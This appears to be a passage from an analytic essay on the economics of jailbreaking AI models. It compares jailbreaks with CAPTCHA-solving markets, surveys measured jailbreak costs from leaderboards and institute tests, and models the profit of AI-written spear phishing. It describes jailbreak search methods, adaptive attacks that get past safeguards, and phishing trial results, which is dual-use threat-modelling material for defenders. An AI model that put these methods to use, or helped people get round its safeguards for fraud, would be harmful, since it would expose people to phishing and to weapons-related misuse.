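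It is hard to tell how big this market is. Group-IB, which sells protection against jailbreaks, counted 251 forum posts asking for or offering them in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024, but the count doesn't show how many were sold. It also found just over 1,000 users of chatbots made for crime, which cost $30 to $200 a month. If all of them paid every month, the sellers would take in roughly $30,000 to $200,000 a month. That is a small industry, but its revenue could pay for dozens of ten-hour jailbreaks a month.

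Selling to strangers also shortens a jailbreak's useful life, because defenders read the same forums. In one case Group-IB describes, a jailbreak template went on sale in October, public sets of defensive rules covered it by December, and the seller released a new version weeks later. If a new version costs $1,000 and lasts two months, five subscribers at $100 a month cover the cost. A seller with a modest number of customers can therefore afford to keep up with the fixes, while someone who posts a jailbreak for free has less reason to repair it.

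How much harm sharing a jailbreak adds depends on what triggers the fix. If the developer needs 30 days to block the jailbreak however many people use it, sharing it with a hundred people as active as its finder multiplies the misuse by about a hundred. If the developer notices only after 10,000 requests, sharing adds to the misuse only if the finder would have made fewer requests than that. An attacker who needs all 10,000 therefore has good reason to keep the jailbreak private, while one who needs ten can sell access to the rest and lose very little.

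As a result, the easiest jailbreaks to get are probably also the first to stop working. An expert whose jailbreak stops working can adapt it, while an unskilled user has to wait for someone else to do so. Skill still matters after a jailbreak is found, but mainly for attackers who need reliable access for a long time.

### How hired labour beat the CAPTCHA

CAPTCHAs are the closest precedent for a barrier that resists automation. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a line of distorted letters, that a website uses to check that a visitor is human. Websites adopted them to stop spammers from opening thousands of accounts automatically. Spammers got around them by paying people to solve them.

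In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the CAPTCHA-solving business as both customers and workers. For about five months, they sent each of eight solving services a puzzle from a popular website every five minutes. They also signed up as workers at two sites that recruit solvers. To avoid solving puzzles for spammers, they sent every puzzle they received back to the same service as paying customers and returned its answer. They also tested two software solvers and interviewed the owner of a solving service, whom they call Mr. E.

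The services charged from $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles, and the cheap ones worked well. Most services got 86 to 89% of answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents. The researchers sent puzzles in 21 languages to find out where the workers lived, and the answers suggested that most were in China, India and other places with low wages. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the industry could solve about a million puzzles a day. Workers solved almost all of them by hand, so the total cost grew in proportion to the number of puzzles.

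Software ought to have been cheaper, since each extra puzzle costs a program almost nothing. The researchers worked out when it would be. Suppose a new solver costs $10,000 to write and gets 30% of puzzles right, while human labour costs $0.50 per thousand. The solver has to replace

$10,000 / $0.0005 = 20 million

human solutions to pay for itself. At 30% accuracy that takes about 67 million attempts. Twenty million solutions were about 20 days' work for the entire industry, so a single solver for a single kind of puzzle would have needed a very long useful life.

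A program that solved captchas was unlikely to stay useful for long. In December 2009 a blog reported that a program could solve puzzles from reCaptcha, a widely used service. By late January reCaptcha had changed its puzzles, and nobody updated the program. Heavy use also exposes a solver, because website operators notice when the share of correct answers changes. Mr. E had tried software and called it "a big waste of time". Xrumer, a popular $540 program for spamming forums, originally relied on its own solvers, but in 2009 its developer added connections to services where people solve the puzzles.

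Human workers adapted to new puzzles more easily. One Microsoft site introduced a CAPTCHA that asked visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Within five weeks, one service offered to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price.

CAPTCHAs still helped, because they made the least profitable spam unprofitable. Motoyama and colleagues took the revenue from one spam email to be about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand, the CAPTCHA for a new email account costs $0.001 to solve, so the spammer has to send 100 messages from the account to earn that back. If the provider closes the account after 50, the spammer loses money. This is the a/b calculation for banned accounts, with a equal to $0.001. Google later required phone verification for some sign-ups, and Gmail accounts that had sold for $8 per thousand became hard to buy at any price.

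### What AI has done to CAPTCHAs

Software for solving CAPTCHAs is no longer niche. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) concluded that CAPTCHA providers were failing to stop automated solvers, though harder puzzles still cost more to solve. By 2026, services could mix people and machines without customers knowing which solved their CAPTCHAs. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven services that charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs. All seven got past the puzzle-based version of reCaptcha in all 100 trials. Some took under ten seconds, which suggests software, and others took 40 seconds or more, which is consistent with human workers.

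People are still paid to solve CAPTCHAs, and *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) puts the price of these services at a stable $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs. One earlier solver built on a general AI model cost $24 per thousand, at least six times as much. *COGNITION* (2025) found that GPT-5 could solve the easier kinds for under 10 cents per success, but six hard kinds cost ten to a hundred times more. Models have improved since, so those six may no longer be hard.

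The break-even calculation from 2010 depended on the high cost of replacing a solver after every change, and AI can lower that cost too. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, paired a small, fast image recogniser with a slower general model that anyone can download. When the recogniser's confidence is low, the general model answers, and its answer becomes training data for the recogniser. After an alteration to the images reduced the recogniser's accuracy to zero, it recovered by retraining on the general model's answers, without human help, and it kept recovering through a simulated year of monthly changes. A solver that cost $10 to renew, instead of $10,000, would pay for itself after replacing only 20,000 human solutions. However, the simulated changes only altered the images, and switching to a different kind of puzzle might set such a solver back further.

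Many websites have responded by replacing the puzzle with a score based on the visitor's browser and account history. The solving services passed one such check, reCaptcha v3, only 23% of the time on average. But Ousat and colleagues also found that AI agents could pass it almost every time, at no measurable extra cost per attempt, from a browser with a long-used personal account. The attacker's main expense had changed from a small payment for every puzzle to a fixed cost for a trusted account.

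### How jailbreaks differ from CAPTCHAs

Almost anyone can solve a CAPTCHA, so CAPTCHA-solving services could recruit wherever wages were lowest. At 12 seconds each, a million puzzles take about 420 people an eight-hour day. A million jailbreaks at one expert hour each would take 125,000 experts working the same hours, and there aren't that many to hire. Developers can therefore expect the need for skill to limit misuse much more than it limited CAPTCHA solving, provided that every request needs a new jailbreak.

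That condition often fails because a jailbreak, unlike a CAPTCHA solution, may work thousands of times. CAPTCHA-solving services had to pay a worker for every puzzle, but an attacker pays the expert only once for a reusable jailbreak, so a shortage of experts does little to limit the number of requests.

Jailbreaks also differ from CAPTCHAs in which side has the harder job. Motoyama and colleagues point out that in most security contests, the attacker produces new variants and the defender has the harder job of recognising them. CAPTCHAs reversed these roles, because the website produced the new variants and the attacker's software had to recognise the letters. This is a large part of why solving software had such a short useful life. Jailbreaks follow the usual pattern, since attackers write new prompts and the developer's classifiers have to recognise them. A developer can still block a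 particular jailbreak quickly, but shouldn't assume that attackers will give up on finding new ones as Mr. E gave up on software.

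## Measuring how much skill and money a jailbreak takes

The $1,000 discovery cost in the examples so far was invented. Testers have taken real measurements, but in different units: attack success rates, hours of expert work, dollars spent on a search or computing used. Converting between them requires assumptions about wages, prices and skill, and tests of the same model can give very different results. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability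 gains* (2026). Those grades apply to jailbreaks that have already been found, so they don't measure the cost of finding one.

### Success rates

Most published tests report a success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak gets a harmful answer. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, the tracker put the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

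Attackers can try more than once, so these figures are less reassuring than they look. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average against Gemini 4 Neon and 71 against GPT-6.2 Astra. At an assumed 5 cents per request, those attempts would cost 90 cents and $3.55. Real attackers would probably pay more, because repeating a failed attempt doesn't always help and dozens of requests about chemical weapons may well get an account banned. These estimates are also for a single harmful answer, which is worth much less than a universal jailbreak.

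Tests that allow several attempts have a different flaw. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models, each tested with ten attempts. One complies on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. The attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

The result also depends on which attacks the tester chose and which safeguards were switched on. OpenAI reports that, on its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Yet Timm and colleagues, whose test is discussed below, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, including hacking. The results most likely differ because OpenAI measured how often the model itself refuses, while Timm and colleagues attacked the whole product, including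 the classifiers around the model.

A developer can also get a perfect score by making a model refuse everything. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines resistance to common jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless requests. The combined score helps someone choosing a model, but it is harder to use for estimating an attacker's cost.

### Expert hours

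The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In two tests on systems released six months apart, the time rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost any other kind.

In the first test, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while in the second, the UK AI Security Institute had to develop a new jailbreak. At $100 an hour, the cost rose from about $17 to $700, which many criminals could still afford. The bigger change is in who could do the work, because far fewer people can invent a new jailbreak than can look up a known weakness.

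The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies with the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A threat modeller worried about fraud therefore shouldn't use the seven-hour figure, even if it accurately describes the same company's defences against bioweapons. Davies also described differences between providers, with some of the latest models taking around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours.

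More advanced models are not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a standard capability test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the longer times mostly to the effort some companies put into their safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described its safeguards as OpenAI's strongest to date. The institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

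The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives no comparable time for OpenAI's newest models, because the testers ran them with their cyber safeguards disabled. The tests measure what the models can do for an attacker who has already got past the safeguards.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It is measured from when an expert starts work on a new model, so it excludes the expert's years of training and the tools the team had already built. The institute's attackers have also improved. If a model takes seven hours to break in 2025 and its successor takes seven hours in 2026, the successor is probably better defended, because the team attacking it was stronger. An outsider with less practice would need longer in both years, but nobody has published how much longer.

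### Developers' red-teaming hours and bounties

Developers also count hours, but they usually add up the time of everyone who took part. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on its Constitutional Classifiers refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming", which means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. That total isn't comparable with the institute's seven hours. If 100 people each try for 30 hours and all fail, the total is 3,000 hours, but the test has only shown that 30 hours was too little for anyone in that group, and a better attacker might need ten. Davies reports that the institute found a number of attacks while working with Anthropic on these classifiers, and that the two then fixed them together.

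A bounty, which is a reward for reporting a working jailbreak, helps estimate in dollars how much effort a jailbreak takes, but the size of the reward matters as much as whether anyone claims it. If someone claims a $10,000 bounty, at least one person could find a jailbreak with effort they valued at less than $10,000. If nobody claims it, the jailbreak may be too hard to find, or the people able to find it may earn more by selling it. A seller with 20 subscribers paying $100 a month takes in $12,000 in six months, so an unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

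Other claims by developers only compare a model with an earlier one. For example, OpenAI's safety documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", based on internal and external testing and new rounds of automated red-teaming. The claim may well be right, but a threat modeller can't use it to estimate the cost of jailbreaking GPT-6 Astra without knowing how much it cost to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol.

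### How FAR.AI tested four models

The most detailed dollar figures come from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 it published results for four leading models: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

Timm and colleagues built candidate jailbreaks from their 67 components, which allow more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 candidates at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand, choosing components that tend to work in practice. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 in each.

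Trying all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain, and it advanced in any domain where it succeeded on at least half. They then tried it on 24 new requests per domain, where it again had to succeed on at least half. Candidates that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal for that model and domain. The small first stage rules out few universal candidates, because one that truly works 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing it.

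| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is what the researchers spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying the average by that number gives total spending of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

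A candidate jailbreak needed to pass in only one domain to count, and none passed in biology on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it describes the $58 jailbreak as extracting harmful information in every domain. The post also gives an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The average for a single domain can be lower than the overall average because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts once in each of them but only once in the total.

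Three automated judges classified each answer as harmful or harmless, and the researchers compared their verdicts with people's on 600 answers. The judges rarely marked a harmless answer as harmful, but they missed 24% of the harmful ones. The table therefore probably undercounts universal jailbreaks and overstates the cost of finding one.

Missed successes matter most in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The judges missed a third of the genuine successes there. If that rate was the same for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fall below the 75% threshold. The rate can't have been quite that uniform, because the same test found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the older Grok 4.3. But some candidates that fell short may have been universal. Biology is probably still the best-defended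 domain, as the institute's times also suggest, but by a smaller margin than the count of zero implies.

The judges also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Detailed but wrong instructions are useless to an attacker, and the cost of a jailbreak doesn't include the cost of discovering that they're wrong.

### What an attacker who wants one jailbreak would pay

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop searching after finding it. To estimate that attacker's bill, Timm and colleagues used a model whose main parts are

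cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The price per attempt depends on the length of the requests and answers and on the provider's fees. The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on the share that work. If one candidate in 50 works, the attacker tries 50 on average.

Attempts per candidate depend on how carefully the attacker tests. The modelled attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. Those that pass go through a longer test, for a total of 103 requests. That is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. If a share s of candidates pass the short test, the average number of attempts per candidate is

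8 + s × (103 − 8)

With invented figures, suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal and 5% pass the short test. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate and pays

$0.10 × 50 × 12.75 ≈ $64

Giving every candidate the full test would cost $515 instead. The real results show a similar saving:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
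|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Where random search found a jailbreak, the modelled cost is $102 to $581. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

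These figures measure something different from the averages of $58 and $278. For Grok 4.5's cyber domain, the average cost per jailbreak found is $24 and the modelled cost is $206, more than eight times as much. The modelled attacker requires a longer final test and gives less credit to candidates that barely pass. The average is closer to the costs of a seller who wants many jailbreaks and can tolerate a few unreliable ones. Someone who needs ten answers might pay less than either figure, because they would use the first candidate that seemed to work.

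Timm and colleagues also raise the modelled cost when the successful candidates resemble one another, because ten variations on one idea are a single weakness. This adjustment makes sense for judging how easily a developer could fix the problem, but less sense for estimating what an attacker would spend. If 20 candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker trying them in random order will need about 50 tries to find one, however similar the 20 are. The modelled costs may therefore be somewhat too high.

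On the other hand, the formula leaves out the cost of accounts that the provider bans during the search. In the invented example, the attacker sends about 640 harmful requests before finding a jailbreak. If each account costs $20 and lasts for 50 requests, as before, the search uses up about 13 accounts, and its total cost rises from $64 to more than $300. If the provider bans accounts quickly, replacing them could easily be the largest cost of the search.

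FAR.AI says its dollar figures measure difficulty and warns against reading them as market prices. The figures apply to an attacker who already has the toolkit, and FAR.AI doesn't estimate what building or buying one would cost. The ranking of the four models stays the same when the researchers change their assumptions, which makes it more trustworthy than any single dollar figure.

### What "over $14,200" means

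When every candidate failed, Timm and colleagues had no success rate to put into the formula, so they used a statistical rule to set a minimum cost. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would work, because a higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one success. An attacker would then need to try more than 330 candidates on average, which the researchers estimated would cost over $14,200.

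This minimum applies only to someone who draws random combinations from the same components and doesn't learn from the model's answers. It also assumes that a working combination exists. If none does, the search would go on forever.

Two tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the testing method can matter. Timm and colleagues tested the model in the week of June 29 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. The UK institute had earlier broken its cyber safeguards in six hours, which would cost $600 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain the difference, but it is just as plausible that a skilled person who adapts to the model's responses can find weaknesses that a random search would miss.

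Claude Fable 5 has a similar history. Three days after the model's release in June, *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that a security researcher had bypassed its filters in less than 48 hours. Anthropic had added its new classifier by July 1, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later. The figure of "over $14,200" therefore applies to the mid-July safeguards and cannot confirm or refute a claim about the model as released in June.

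The minimum cost is also an average, so a lucky attacker may pay much less. If 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, someone who tried only 100, for less than a third of the average cost, would have a 26% chance of finding one that worked. If many attackers searched independently, one of them would probably succeed early and could share the result.

The figure is also no basis for ranking the models that share it. Claude Fable 5 has the same figure in every domain as Grok 4.5 has in biology, because the figure mostly reflects the size of the test. FAR.AI could have raised it by testing more candidates, even with the same safeguards.

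### Computing

Dollar prices change whenever a provider changes its fees. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead counted the arithmetic operations an attack needs. When a model with N parameters processes L tokens (words or parts of words), it performs about

2 × N × L

operations. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes a 300-token answer therefore performs about 4.2 trillion. The researchers added up the operations for everything an automated attack did, including any second model that helped with it and the judge that checked the answers.

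In the study, each attack had up to ten attempts at each harmful request. The results form a risk-compute curve, with the average computing spent per request on the horizontal axis and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far on the vertical axis. A steep curve means that the model takes little computing to break. Models can be compared by the amount of computing at which their curves reach 50%.

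One study compared models of different sizes from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. To reach a 50% success rate, a compute-intensive attack needed 20 trillion operations per request against the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 400 trillion, or 20 times as many, against the version with 7 billion. For a simpler attack, the number increased only by a factor of 2.8, from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion, and the attack still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts. An attacker would choose the simpler attack, so the twentyfold increase offers no protection unless something else blocks the simpler one.

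Extra safety training had uneven effects. The attack that uses less computing needed slightly more operations to break a safety-trained version of another small model, Qwen3-4B, than to break the ordinary version (24.5 trillion instead of 21.2 trillion). The computing-heavy attack never reached a 50% success rate against the ordinary version within ten attempts, but it did against the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations. The computation needed to break the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold by type of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

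The curves can also show when more spending stops helping. When the researchers prepared an attack on one small model and used it on another, its success rate levelled off at about 15% of requests, even with a bigger budget. An average cost per success would hide this limit, because it suggests that an attacker can always buy more successes at the same price.

All these models are very cheap to break in absolute terms. The most demanding runs took up to ten hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. If the chip costs $1 an hour, each request costs 5 cents. But the models have at most 8 billion parameters and no outside classifiers, and the computing-heavy attack needs access to a model's internal workings, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give their customers. The comparisons between attacks are therefore useful to a threat modeller, but the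 amounts are not a sound estimate of the discovery cost for a leading commercial model. Counting operations also leaves out the work of inventing the attacks.

### Whether a machine can replace the expert

On weakly defended models, a machine can do nearly all of the searching. One random candidate in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and one in 56 was for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues describe the gain from using an expert's candidates as roughly tenfold, based on the number of jailbreaks found. But the expert pool was half the size of the random pool, so the gain per candidate was about 12-fold for Grok 4.5 and 26-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

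Yet this expertise is worth little to someone who wants one jailbreak. Even if an expert's advice made the search free, it would save only $58 on Grok 4.5, enough to pay the expert for about 35 minutes at $100 an hour. On Gemini 3.1 Pro it would save $278, or less than three hours' pay. An attacker who already has the toolkit would usually do better to run the random search than to pay an expert.

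The expert's choices also didn't reveal new kinds of weakness in these two models. Random candidates did best in almost exactly the same domains as the expert's. A cheap random search therefore gives a good idea of where a skilled attacker would succeed, at least on a model where the search finds anything.

Attackers can jailbreak some models without developing a new method. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in May 2026 and found that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged, so attackers only needed the time to find it online.

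Against strongly defended models, however, neither the random candidates nor the expert's worked. The expert pool wasn't a full test of human skill, because one person chose all 500 candidates, had to spread them evenly across 23 basic approaches, and didn't tailor them to any particular model. The UK institute's experts, who can change course after every refusal, have broken every system they have tested.

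Attacks that adapt are also much stronger than fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose results Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise, got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each one, although those defences had almost never failed in their original tests. This adaptation can also be automated. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI also found universal jailbreaks through automated red-teaming and used them to improve the safeguards of GPT-5.6.

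So jailbreaks for the strongest models can be automated, but not cheaply. Adaptive searches cost much more than FAR.AI's fixed candidates, and experts still had to invent the search methods. That may keep them out of ordinary criminals' reach for a while, but it is a weak barrier against a well-funded group. It will weaken further if the methods spread or AI models learn to invent them.

Whether a jailbreak needs an expert depends on the model, the domain and the date. For hacking with Grok 4.5 in July 2026, a threat modeller can assume that anyone with a suitable toolkit can find a jailbreak for $24 to $206. For hacking with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the best figure is six hours of work by some of the world's most experienced attackers. For biological requests to Claude Fable 5 in mid-July, the only figure is a minimum for one search method, so the modeller should test whether the conclusions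 change across a wide range of values.

Any of these entries can go out of date with the next release, and newer models aren't always safer. When SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the ten universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance for biology disappeared. In the other four domains, the new model had at least as many as the old one.

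## Working out what each target costs after the jailbreak

A jailbreak gets answers out of a model, but to profit from them a fraudster still has to choose targets, tailor the attack to each one, carry it out and turn the result into money. The first three steps have a cost for every target, including people who ignore the message, while the last has a cost only when someone falls for it.

Let c be the cost per target of choosing, tailoring and delivering. Let p be the share of targets who click on a link, q the share of clickers from whom the attacker gets money, V the amount each of them brings in, and m the cost of cashing it out. The yield is p·q, and the average profit per target is

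p·q·(V − m) − c

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of targets click, 2% of those lose $150 each, and cashing out costs $50 per victim. Each target is then worth 20 cents on average. That pays for about 100 seconds of work at the US minimum wage, which is too little time to research anybody. A model that does the research for 3 cents makes the attack profitable.

### Trials of AI-written spear phishing

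Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, by offering a $5 gift card. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups. For two groups, an automated tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile of their work and colleagues, and wrote an email based on it. In one of those two groups, a human could correct the result before it went out.

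*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university. To tailor emails with AI, the researchers started with only email addresses and used open-weight models that they ran themselves.

| Trial | Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary phishing | 12% |
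| | Written by experts, same text for the whole group | 54% |
| | Tailored by AI | 54% |
| | Tailored by AI, with human corrections | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| | Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| | Tailored by AI | 10.0% |
| | Tailored by a person | 24.2% |

In both trials, AI made it very cheap to tailor emails. Heiding and colleagues needed 23 minutes to research a target by hand and another 10 to write the email, which would cost about $4 at the minimum wage. Their tool did both for roughly 4 cents. Czybik and colleagues paid about $120 to produce 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. Each email took 45 seconds to generate on one rented graphics chip.

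The trials had different results for how well the emails work. In the smaller one, AI matched the experts, but each group had only about 25 people, so a single click moved the result by four percentage points. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project. Because the trial compared AI's individual emails with one good group email, it is weak evidence on whether AI can match a person who tailors each message.

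Czybik and colleagues compared AI with a senior researcher, who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets and got 2.4 times as many of them to click as the AI did. But even at the minimum wage, the researcher's time cost 85 cents per target, or $3.50 per click, compared with 30 cents per click for AI.

The larger trial probably overstates the benefit of tailoring. Czybik and colleagues report that tailored AI emails got 2.74 times as many clicks as generic ones. But the tailored emails went only to people with some public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people with none. About 600 people with public information got a generic email, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, people who got tailored emails clicked about 1.7 times as often.

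More public information about a target didn't make the emails more effective. The click rate was over 12% for people with little or moderate public information but about 6% for those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, so fewer concrete details reached the email. Better models may fix this, and in a small side test ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the models used in the trial.

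The 10% figure could be too low for an ordinary workplace, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this probably did little to inflate the figure, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked, or about one click per 22 emails. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the volunteers more vulnerable.

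In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 US workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake, so the study is better evidence of what makes an email convincing than of how many people would click.

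*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an AI system that makes scam phone calls, which would cost an attacker about 39 cents each. The system got sensitive information from 33% of participants who knew the risks well and 77% of those who had no warning. The saving over human callers is smaller than for email, because 39 cents would also pay for about three minutes of minimum-wage work. Most of the cost is for generating the voice, so the price of speech software matters more here than the price of the language model.

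### What the profit estimates assume

Heiding and colleagues went on to estimate what their emails would earn. They took V to be $136, an industry estimate, and assumed that a criminal spends 4 cents per email on the AI and one cent on delivery. (Spam filters block web domains that send too much mail, so the attacker has to keep buying new ones.) They had no data on q and borrowed it from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of website visitors become customers, with a median of 2.35%. At the median, an AI-written email brings in

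54% × 2.35% × $136 ≈ $1.72

for 5 cents and a minute of the attacker's time. On these figures, a phisher using AI earns $66 an hour more than the average American worker, while one who writes emails by hand earns $31 an hour less. For large audiences, they estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

The comparison is unfair to the human phisher because it counts 30 minutes of work for each hand-written email, although the email that achieved 54% went unchanged to the whole group. Half an hour spread over 25 people is 72 seconds each, and at that rate the human phisher would earn about $51 an hour more than the average worker. AI does have an advantage when an audience is too varied for one email to suit everybody, as Heiding and colleagues point out.

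An attacker also has to build the tool first, which Heiding and colleagues estimated would take 260 hours of an engineer's time, costing $16,120. For an attacker in a low-wage country, they calculated that the tool pays for itself after about 10,200 targets at the median conversion rate and 54,100 at the lowest.

Those numbers depend heavily on the 54% click rate. At the 10% rate from the larger trial, the break-even point at the median rises to about 90,000 targets, and at the lowest conversion rate the attacker loses money on every email. Coding tools have presumably made the software cheaper to build since 2024, but that doesn't help an attacker who loses money on every email.

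Heiding and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the time it takes to turn a click into revenue, so their profit estimates are probably too high. In the formula, they set m to zero.

### Giving the targeted attacker a model

The measured costs can replace the hour of work in Herley's comparison of mass and targeted attackers. Carl, the mass attacker, spent $2,800 and made 28 sales of $100. Klara, the targeted attacker, has the same budget. The AI rows in the table assume 3 cents for tailoring and one cent for delivery. The jailbreak costs $700, or seven expert hours at $100 each. The last row adds the cost of banned accounts, which was 40 cents per request in the earlier invented example, and assumes one request per email.

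| How Klara works | Targets she can reach | Share who must pay $100 to match Carl |
|---|---|---|
| One hour per target by hand | 386 | 7.3% |
| Seven minutes per target by hand | 3,300 | 0.85% |
| AI that needs no jailbreak | 70,000 | 0.04% |
| AI after a $700 jailbreak | 52,500 | 0.05% |
| AI after a $700 jailbreak, with account bans | 4,800 | 0.59% |

Paying an expert for the jailbreak reduces Klara's reach by a quarter, but she can still contact 136 times as many people as she could by hand. A jailbreak that nobody can automate can therefore support a mass attack in which every message is personalized. Account bans reduce her reach much more, because they add to the cost of every email.

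Her advantage would also shrink if the jailbreak soon stopped working. If the developer blocked it every 1,000 requests and each repair cost $200, repairs would add 20 cents to the cost of a 4-cent email. Many phishers won't need an expert's jailbreak, though. Heiding and colleagues easily got past the safeguards they met, and they note that only the sender's intention separates a good phishing email from a legitimate one.

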